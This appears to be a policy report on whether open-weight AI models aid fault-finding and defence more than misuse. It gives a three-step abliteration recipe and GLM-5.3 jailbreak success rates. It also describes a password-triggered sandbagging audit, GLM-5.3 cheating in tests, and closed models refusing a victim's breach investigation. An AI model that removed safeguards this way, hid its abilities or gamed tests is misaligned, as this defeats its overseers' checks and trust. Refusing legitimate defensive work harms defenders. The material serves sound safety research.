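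This is good evidence for the first half of B2, because researchers found a fault, explained it and proposed repairs. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* claims that people understand how shallow refusals are "only because researchers could study open weights directly". The company publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in the claim, which is slightly too strong. Researchers had already removed the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They didn't need the weights to see that the refusals were fragile, but comparing the base and finished models token by token helped to show why. Three of the eight researchers who wrote the 2024 paper worked at Google DeepMind, part of the company that makes Gemma, so they weren't all outsiders.

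### Abilities that prompting misses

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the knowledge was gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to a small Llama 3 model and gave it multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with specially designed prompts and by altering the model.

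The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best of five prompting techniques raised the score only to 28%, but altering the model raised it to 66%. An examiner who could only send prompts would have concluded that the method worked.

Six of the other seven methods failed in the same way. Prompts never raised the score above 39%, but alterations brought it back to between 57% and 71%. The remaining method held the score to 36%, but it damaged the model so badly that it often couldn't write fluently.

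These results matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can alter it, but they are also useful for closed models. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting technique in 64 of 65 versions of the model, and at least as much as a private prompting technique that UK AISI supplied in 60 of them. An examiner who can fine-tune a closed model therefore gets a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might bring out. However, all 65 versions came from one small model, and others may behave differently.

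Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include alterations of this kind. Thinking Machines did fine-tune versions of its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, and found they were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. The company cites both Che and colleagues and Qi and colleagues in explaining its approach, so outside research has probably influenced how at least one developer tests its models.

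### When examiners have the weights and still fail

Examiners with access to the weights can still miss a fault, especially one that somebody has hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three didn't sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the examiners.

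The examining team had 160 working hours to question the models and study their internal activity. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test was enough to restore its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the examiners couldn't reliably tell which models had been sandbagging.

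This was a hard test, because the first team had trained its models to deceive and knew roughly what the examiners would try. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to find. The result also comes from a single contest with one team of three or four examiners. Taylor and colleagues have since published the models, so others can try to do better.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

Tracing where a model learned something requires its training data as well as its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open-weight models are easier to hold to account, but accepts that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training without the data and code.

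*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined why language models make different moral judgements in different languages. Part of the study used OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, because Ai2 had published all its training data. The researchers used OLMoTrace, which searches that data for word-for-word matches with passages in the model's answers. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from the first and largest stage of training. For answers in other languages, a larger share came from the later stages, perhaps because the first stage contained so little text in those languages.

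A developer who wanted more consistent answers would therefore have an idea of which data to look at. In a language model, that is about as close as anyone can get to finding the faulty line in a program. But a match shows only that the model saw the same words in training, not that they caused the answer. To check whether they did, someone would have to change the data and retrain the model, which is possible with OLMo but expensive.

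### Faults found by asking questions

Outsiders can find many faults without access to the weights. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often ten models invented academic references. Anyone can test for this by asking a model for references and looking them up. The five open-weight models invented references 41.3% of the time on average, and the five closed models 42.3%. The best and worst models were both closed, at 11.4% and 56.8%.

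The open-weight models in the study did not invent fewer references than the closed ones, although one might expect them to if openness led developers to fix more faults. But ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and according to the study, a different selection might give a different result. The models also came from different developers, whose skill and budgets probably matter more for this fault than whether they publish the weights.

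Testing a model by asking it questions has some advantages over studying its weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that such testing works on any model and shows how the system would behave in practice. Questioning a closed service tests the whole product, including the filters most users would encounter, which someone studying downloaded weights may never see. But an outsider can't tell whether the model or a filter refused a request, as Casper and colleagues noted in their paper on audits. If a filter did, the model may be much less safe than it looks.

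Examiners can find serious faults without a model's weights, but they often need the developer's help. Some of the most worrying faults of 2026 were found in closed models, including GPT-6 Astra's forbidden supply-chain attacks. UK AISI found those attacks by testing the model without its standard safeguards, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Open-weight models can also help people investigate failures elsewhere. When Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 breach, it didn't yet know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted to use AI to work out what had happened.

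Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to investigate an attack on its systems with leading closed models, using their commercial services. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. According to CBS News, the models that refused included Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours, which it says would usually have taken days. The attacker's data, and the stolen passwords and keys mentioned in it, never left the company's systems.

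Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It is the main host of open models, so it benefits if they take this advice, but it also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed services.

Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance, and Anthropic introduced special access levels for security professionals that October. But a company that hadn't applied before an attack would still lose time, and even an approved company would have to send its secrets to another company's servers. The case is therefore good evidence that some defenders need a capable open-weight model. It supports B3, that openness helps defenders, more than B2, because it involved using GLM-5.2 as a tool rather than examining the model itself.

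### Who fixes what outsiders find

The second half of B2 is that somebody repairs the faults, but there is little public evidence that developers of open-weight models have changed later versions because of outside reports.

In the clearest case, the security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, until the model gave dangerous information about weapons and cyberattacks. CBS News reports that Moonshot did not reply when Mindgard told it about the problem, or when CBS News asked for comment. Moonshot may have used Mindgard's report without saying so, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

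Ai2 is much more open about what it changes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the limitations of each version guide work on the next. For OLMo 2, the developers mainly worked on training stability and on the choice and order of training data. These changes show that a developer can learn from an open model's faults, but they came from the developers' own aims, and a closed developer could have made them too.

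With open weights, outsiders can fix a model without waiting for the developer. Besides their unlearning experiments, Che and colleagues tested nine downloadable versions of a Llama 3 model. One was Meta's own, and other people had trained seven to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Users of a closed model can't make or share repairs like these. But somebody had trained the ninth version to comply with harmful requests, and Che and colleagues could get past the safety training of the other eight by altering the models.

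Outsiders can repair a model for people who want the repair. A hospital that downloads a model can correct its answers about dosages and keep using the corrected copy, but a hospital that doesn't know about the fault won't benefit. Repairs also don't prevent misuse, since people who want harmful answers will keep the old version. One good patch from the maintainers of ordinary software can protect most users, but each user of an open-weight model has to find and choose the repaired version.

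### Deep access without publication

Researchers may be able to get most of the benefits of open weights even if the developer doesn't publish them. Casper and colleagues, in the same paper on audits, propose letting outside examiners run any experiment on a closed model without being able to copy its weights. The examiners could work through a special programming interface or in a secure room at the developer's offices, under contracts like those auditors sign in other industries. Their analysis suggests that examiners could use every technique they could with full access to the weights, but couldn't copy them.

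Both main experiments described above could be done this way. Qi and colleagues needed the base model and its probabilities, and Che and colleagues needed to alter the model and test the result. To trace answers to training data, examiners would also need the developer to share that data.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, suggest giving researchers the minimum access their work requires. This limits the spread of dangerous abilities while allowing outside research. Deciding on that minimum is difficult. A study of biased answers may need only prompts, while a search for hidden abilities needs fine-tuning, and researchers can't always predict what they will need next.

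Practice has lagged behind these proposals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that developers' interfaces were not deep or flexible enough for much of this research. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reported that policy in the EU, the UK and the US set no minimum conditions for access. Companies that sign an EU code of practice must now give evaluators adequate resources. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) tries to make this requirement more precise by separating access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. But in May 2026, experts at a meeting of RUSI, a British think tank, still had no shared definition of sufficient access. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent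 on private companies.

### Who chooses the examiners

The main objection to vetted access is that the developer usually does the vetting. It can favour friendly researchers, limit what they look at, or decline to invite them back. OpenAI, for example, chose who would review the Hugging Face breach and limited them to one week of it. OpenAI (2026) said that the two groups would publish the terms of their engagement, which lets readers see the limits of the review but doesn't remove them.

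Companies also have reasons to keep access limited. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying over the EU's AI law in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

A partial solution is to have someone else choose the researchers, such as a regulator or a neutral board like the one proposed for staged releases. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also warns that such programmes could favour well-connected researchers. A neutral board might do this too, but it would have less reason to exclude critics.

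Even a fair process for choosing examiners gives far fewer people access to a model than publishing it does. Suppose a chosen examiner has a 1 in 200 chance of finding an unusual fault. Ten examiners would have about a 5% chance between them, while 1,000 equally good outsiders would have a more than 99% chance. But if each outsider is 100 times less likely to find the fault, because they have less time, skill or computing power, the 1,000 outsiders would also have only about a 5% chance.

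Open-weight models have many skilled users. Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* and found that, among papers using a single family of language models, the share using an open-weight one reached 44.0% in 2026. Most of these scientists were probably using the models as tools, not looking for faults. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Researchers outside China may therefore give some of the most capable open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, less attention than their abilities deserve.

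Supporters of openness also argue that it prevents a few companies from holding too much power. A company that controls both a model and access to it can keep the model's faults quiet. Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, expertise could concentrate in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open-weight models reduce single points of failure. If every hospital relied on the same closed model, one undetected fault could affect them all, although the same would be true if they all downloaded the same open one.

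Outsiders can maintain their skills by working on open-weight models, and some of what they learn applies to closed models. But the strongest closed models are months ahead of open ones, and new kinds of failure may appear in them first. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what a developer's employees can use and what outsiders can use may grow. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only, so outsiders could have examined it beforehand only if OpenAI had given them access.

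## What open weights add to the risk of misuse

People who want to misuse an open-weight model can download the same file as the researchers who examine it. Premise B3 is that defenders gain more from open weights than attackers do. Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach shows what defenders can gain. Attackers' gains are harder to measure, because they depend on what attackers could already do and nobody can watch them use a downloaded model.

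### Why safeguards stop working

Filters, monitoring and account closures have no effect on someone who runs a downloaded copy, so the only safeguards left are trained refusals, which are part of the weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an attacker who removes these refusals by fine-tuning doesn't have to collect harmful examples, because the model will write them if prompted in the right way. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can also weaken its refusals by accident.

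Another method needs no training. Thinking Machines cites research from 2024 which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls its refusals. People who want to remove them can do it in three steps:

1. Give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the numbers it computes at the same point in each.
2. Average the numbers for each set and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a vector r that points from compliance towards refusal.
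3. Replace each weight matrix W that feeds into those numbers with W − r·rᵀ·W, which removes the part of its output that lies along r.

The edited model can no longer produce the pattern that leads to a refusal, but it keeps most of its other abilities. Programmers call this kind of edit abliteration, and only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the result. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, within days of its launch in August 2026. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

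### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Losing the safeguards matters less if the model adds little to what attackers already have, so many analysts ask about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. To see how the steps work, suppose a browser maker releases a patch, and criminals study it to build an attack on people who haven't installed it yet.

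1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is a small group that can program but has never built an exploit, which is working attack code, for a browser.
2. Establish the existing risk without the open-weight model. Skilled people already build such exploits, and the group could buy one or try to trick a closed model into helping.
3. Establish the existing defences. Browsers usually update themselves, and security software may block the attack.
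4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. In a test by Anthropic, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recent flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and cost $20.40.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. Browser makers can deliver patches faster, but that does nothing for devices that no longer get updates.
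6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The person in the test was a security researcher, and the result includes no comparison with someone working without the model, so it doesn't show how much the criminals would gain.

Even if the group could eventually have built the exploit without help, building it faster can add a lot of risk. Suppose half of the unpatched users install the patch every seven days. An exploit that takes three weeks to build works on 12.5% of users, while one that is ready after a day works on 91%. The model would have increased the number of possible victims about sevenfold without making a new kind of attack possible.

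How much risk open weights add also depends on what the model is compared with. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a meaningful comparison needs a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. An open-weight model that only matches a closed one may still add risk, because the closed one has refusals, filters and someone watching for misuse. The fairer comparison is with the help an attacker could get from the closed model despite these safeguards, or with the best model already available for download.

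### Small additions that accumulate

If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 5%, the total rises by about 63%, because 1.05^10 is about 1.63. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added very little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, accepts that small increases can compound like this.

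One reply is that the risk added by each release may not compound. If ten developers publish models that are equally good at hacking, an attacker needs only one of them, so the other nine add almost no risk. Defences may also improve between releases. If defenders reduce the risk by 5% each time a new model increases it by 5%, the risk after ten releases is about 2% lower than at the start.

Developers can also say that withholding the tenth model wouldn't undo the previous nine. The risk would still be 55% above its original level, compared with 63% if they published it. This is a fair point about the tenth release, but the developers of the second, third and fourth models could have said the same. A sensible precaution is to compare each new model with those available on a fixed starting date, as well as with its latest rivals. The framework similarly recommends periodically reviewing whether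 the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

### What developers tested before publishing

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models in the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

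Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models. The result for DeepSeek and Kimi is the best argument that this addition was small. The 1.2-point gap doesn't show this, because the closed model had safeguards. The study is a good example of how to test an open-weight model, because OpenAI tried to add dangerous abilities as well as remove refusals. However, it only measured answers to test questions, which are easier to produce than a working pathogen.

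Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in three ways. First, its staff tested them for dangerous knowledge and ordinary misuse, including with harmful requests in 17 languages paired with similar-looking harmless ones. Four outside organisations then got early access to the models. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. In the third, the fine-tuning test, removing the refusals made neither model more dangerous than existing open-weight models.

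Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk. This is plausible for models well short of the frontier, and the use of outside testers makes it more credible. But training a model to comply is a weaker test than OpenAI's, which involved training a model to be dangerous. Thinking Machines also argued that defenders already face models at or above this level. If each release is judged against existing models in this way, small additions to risk can accumulate.

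Most developers seem to do much less. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes four criteria for evaluations that take account of the special risks of open weights. It reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. The other 36 aren't necessarily dangerous, since many may be too weak to help anyone do serious harm, but their developers' tests are poor evidence that they are safe.

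### What GLM-5.2 refused

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, but it refused none of the test tasks in either field. The tasks involved offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, so some might have been legitimate requests from a different user.

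CAISI got a less extreme result and described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as "mixed". It found that the safeguards allowed people to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models' safeguards did. The two groups used different requests, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In both groups' tests, the model's own refusals offered little protection against hacking, even before anyone had altered it.

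A model that rarely refuses must still be capable enough to do harm. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested the model on attacks with many steps. GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage but failed to build on that progress, and it solved none of the challenges. A skilled attacker could have used the model for parts of an attack, but it could not yet replace the attacker.

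### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic and compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to defenders in April. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

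In a harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos Preview scored 6 and that two other recent open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. GLM-5.2 had also scored zero, so Z.ai seems to have made real progress in about two months.

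Fasano and colleagues also measured how easily an attacker could get GLM-5.3 to cooperate with a harmful request. Kumari gives the results:

| How the researchers made the request | How often GLM-5.3 cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stated it directly | It refused |
| Presented it as an authorised security exercise | 64% |
| Wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% |
| Used an abliterated version | 100% |

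The 92% fits Qi and colleagues' earlier finding that safety training mostly affects how a model starts its answers. Abliteration also reduced the refusal rate on two of three sets of harmful requests, from above 90% to about 3% on one and 2% on the other, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same.

Anthropic reports that these attacks did not succeed against its own safeguarded models. Abliteration can't work on any closed model, because outsiders don't have the weights to edit. The disguised request is a more informative test, since anyone can try it on Claude. But strict safeguards can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it investigate an attack.

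Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to offer shares to the public, so it benefits if customers and governments regard open-weight rivals as dangerous. However, CAISI and Irregular have also provided evidence for its claims about GLM-5.3's abilities. Kumari reports that CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then, about four months behind the US frontier, and that Anthropic's findings broadly matched CAISI's. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Irregular's testing, the model succeeded at some multistage attacks and broke its instructions in some other tests.

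Other evidence suggests less cause for alarm about open-weight models in general. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and UK evaluation of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. CAISI still found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 on this benchmark. These results came before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so they are weak evidence about that model, but they show how much two leading open-weight models can differ in their ability to carry out exploits.

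Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. The framework that Z.ai published with Concordia AI in November, though not in reply to Anthropic, similarly argues that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The $20.40 exploit doesn't refute this, because that was the price of using Z.ai's own service, where the company can see requests and close accounts. But the exploit came from the smaller Flash version, and criminals can rent computers. The framework also says that a capable team can remove the safeguards and release the result for ordinary users. The cost of hardware therefore keeps out some casual attackers but is unlikely to stop an organised criminal group.

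### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Refusals are fragile partly because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead try to prevent the model from learning it by removing relevant documents from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

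Their filter used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents that might contain dangerous biology, then a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues. The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered ones on knowledge of biological threats but did as well on unrelated subjects.

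The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and found that they resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods. Unlearning is much more fragile. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says researchers have defeated some of the best unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

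Filtering has limits, however. A filtered model can still use the missing information if an attacker supplies it in a prompt or connects the model to a search tool. A filter that catches most dangerous documents also removes many harmless ones. Results also vary, and Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering they tried was ineffective for gpt-oss. It isn't clear whether larger models need stricter filters because they learn more from each document, or whether they can work out what the filter removed. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

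This method suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of experimental results, such as which conditions and materials worked. Thinking Machines argues that a model learns such facts from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. A developer can remove those documents and still have a model that is good at most other things.

Hacking depends much more on abilities that customers want. A model that understands a large program well enough to repair it can also find mistakes that an attacker could use, so a filter that removed this ability would also remove much of the model's programming skill. Models can also learn to hack by practising, since a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled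 environments. This kind of training is much slower in biology, where checking one answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

Z.ai could have left out that practice, which would probably have made GLM-5.3 less dangerous. So developers have some control over how good their models are at hacking, though filtering documents is a poor way to use it. But the same practice also makes a model better at finding flaws to repair, which defenders want.

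### Recorded harm from image models

All of this evidence is about what people could do with a model. The clearest evidence of actual misuse of open weights comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

People also make sexual images of real adults without their consent. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for imitating particular people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the variants targeted women, and many makers signalled that their variants were meant for sexual images. The targets included celebrities, but also social media users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on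 a good home computer. A download doesn't prove that anyone made an abusive image, but so many downloads are hard to explain if people rarely used the variants.

People could doctor photographs long before these models existed, so only part of this harm is marginal risk. But a convincing fake used to take skill and time for each image, and now one small file lets thousands of people make as many as they like. Defenders get no comparable benefit from the same model. A company that hosts an image generator can block requests and put an invisible mark on each picture, but according to the framework, people who run the model themselves can remove such marks.

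Developers of new image models can remove abusive images from the training data, and many already try to. This may not be enough if the model learns what children look like from some pictures and what pornography looks like from others. It also doesn't affect the models people have already downloaded.

### Recorded misuse of text models

Much of the detailed record of text-model misuse concerns closed models, because their developers can see what users do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, grouped into seven areas of harm that include cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent people from trying to misuse a model.

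Anthropic could compile its report on misuse because it keeps records of how people use Claude. Nobody has such records for every copy of GLM-5.3, so the report doesn't show that closed models cause more harm. An investigator might find an altered model on a seized computer, or one openly advertised to criminals. Casper and colleagues mention versions of open-weight models that people had fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. These examples show that the tools exist, but not how much damage they have done. Anthropic's report is also incomplete, since it can include only the misuse that the company noticed and chose to describe.

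One practical difference in the records is that when Anthropic finds an attacker, it can close the account, improve its filters and warn other companies. The attacker may then switch to an open-weight model, which matters more the smaller the gap in capability. That gap has narrowed in hacking, so an attacker who loses an account now has a more capable substitute than a year ago.

In biology, a lack of recorded attacks would be only slightly reassuring, because a single successful attack could kill many people. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This falls well short of showing that the model could give such help. But the uncertainty is a stronger reason against publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

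### Whether defenders gain more

The evidence on sexual images goes against B3, because the harm is widespread and the published models do little to help victims. B3 also looks doubtful for biology, even though no attack has been recorded. Open models can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but an outbreak may spread faster than scientists can test and manufacture them.

B3 is most plausible for hacking, where attackers and defenders want to find the same flaws. Fasano and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and reported them to its maintainer. Defenders can also adapt the model to their own systems and run it privately, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

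Attackers have an advantage too, because they need only one working exploit. Zhang cites an early survey of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Defenders also have to trust an AI-written patch enough to install it on a system people depend on, while an attacker whose AI-written exploit fails can usually try again.

Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders act. A company that searches its own code with GLM-5.3 and installs fixes within days could well be safer because Z.ai published the model. A hospital that takes a year to install patches is probably worse off, because attackers can use the model during that year to turn newly published flaws into exploits.

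## Opening a model's weights in stages

The harm from published weights depends partly on how ready defenders are when the weights appear, which a developer can influence. Weights can't be published in part, but the developer can host the model first, widen access in steps, stop if something goes wrong, and publish the weights last, if at all. Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

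### The steps before the weights

Thinking Machines describes four kinds of access that could come before publication.

| Who gets access | What the step is for | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders, who send the model requests | Finding and patching flaws before attackers have the model | Each defender's access |
| Vetted defenders, who fine-tune it on the developer's servers | Building tools that detect and block attacks | Access and the fine-tuned versions |
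| Vetted safety researchers, who study its inner workings | Learning how it fails and what it can do at worst | Access, if researchers can't copy the weights |
| The public, under monitoring | Seeing how people try to misuse it | Accounts, or the whole service |
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | Use and research without permission | Nothing |

Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is the least familiar of these. Users bring their own data and decide how to train, but the weights stay with the developer. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, and a hosted service would let other defenders do the same. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, and argues that it keeps most of the benefits of openness. Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than only answering requests, because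 users may train the model to stop refusing requests or bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. But the developer can watch what users do and close their accounts.

Closing an account doesn't undo what the user has already done, so an attacker who got a working exploit keeps it. The early steps are reversible only in the sense that the developer can prevent further harm.

At each step, Thinking Machines would choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports. The company also wants to move through the steps quickly, because what defenders learn from one model goes out of date as better ones appear.

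It has not yet decided what evidence should permit the next step, what should stop progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until developers commit to such rules, they can call almost any schedule a staged release.

Before admitting more defenders, a developer could check that the first group has patched most of the vulnerabilities it found. Before opening the model to the public, it could require that outside testers have tried and failed to get the model to help cause serious harm. Before publishing the weights, it could test how dangerous the model becomes when fine-tuned for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

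Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want a similar system of tiers, with weights published only when credible evidence shows that people can manage the risks. They point out that if this is left to companies without a common standard, one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### How much the hosted steps must reveal

The two-period example can show how strong the evidence should be before the developer takes the last step. Suppose again that a model has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that publishing the weights of a harmful model causes a loss of 150. A benign model brings a benefit of 10 per period if its weights are public but only 8 if the developer hosts it, because some users need their own copy.

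The developer hosts the model for one period. If the model is harmful, the harm appears during that period with probability q, causing a loss of 30, and the developer withdraws the model. With probability 1 − q, the harm stays hidden and does no damage as long as the developer keeps the weights private. What should the developer do if no harm appears in the first period?

1. Publishing a benign model adds 2 to the benefits of the second period. The model is benign with probability 0.9, so the expected gain is 1.8.
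2. Publishing a harmful model that the hosted period failed to expose costs 150. The chance of this is 0.1 × (1 − q), so the expected loss is 15 × (1 − q).
3. Publishing is therefore better than continuing to host only if 15 × (1 − q) is less than 1.8, which means that q must be above 0.88.

Publishing at once is worth 3, as before. Hosting first and publishing if nothing goes wrong is worth 1.2 + 12q, where q is the share of harmful models that the hosted period exposes. This is more than 3 once q is above 0.15, so even a fairly uninformative hosted period is better than immediate publication. But the period would have to expose 88% of harmful models to justify publishing afterwards. This threshold is lower for people who value having their own copy more highly, and falls to 70% if hosting brings only half the benefits of open weights.

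A period of public access with few incidents is unlikely to be very informative about misuse after the weights are released. It can reveal ordinary faults and the tricks that careless misusers try. But an attacker who knows that the weights are coming in two weeks has a good reason to wait for them, since nobody can monitor what happens on a private computer. Most of the evidence about misuse therefore has to come from testers who deliberately do what an attacker would do with the weights.

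### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without publishing its weights. The model shares a base model with GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as that training increased. Its score on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

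Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai planned to publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. The safeguards included trained refusals and systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. A select group of partners would get access first, and only verified users could use the most sensitive cyber functions.

Z.ai also explained its plan to publish the weights, arguing that small security teams and open-source maintainers need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control those tools. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and to give defenders access to its models.

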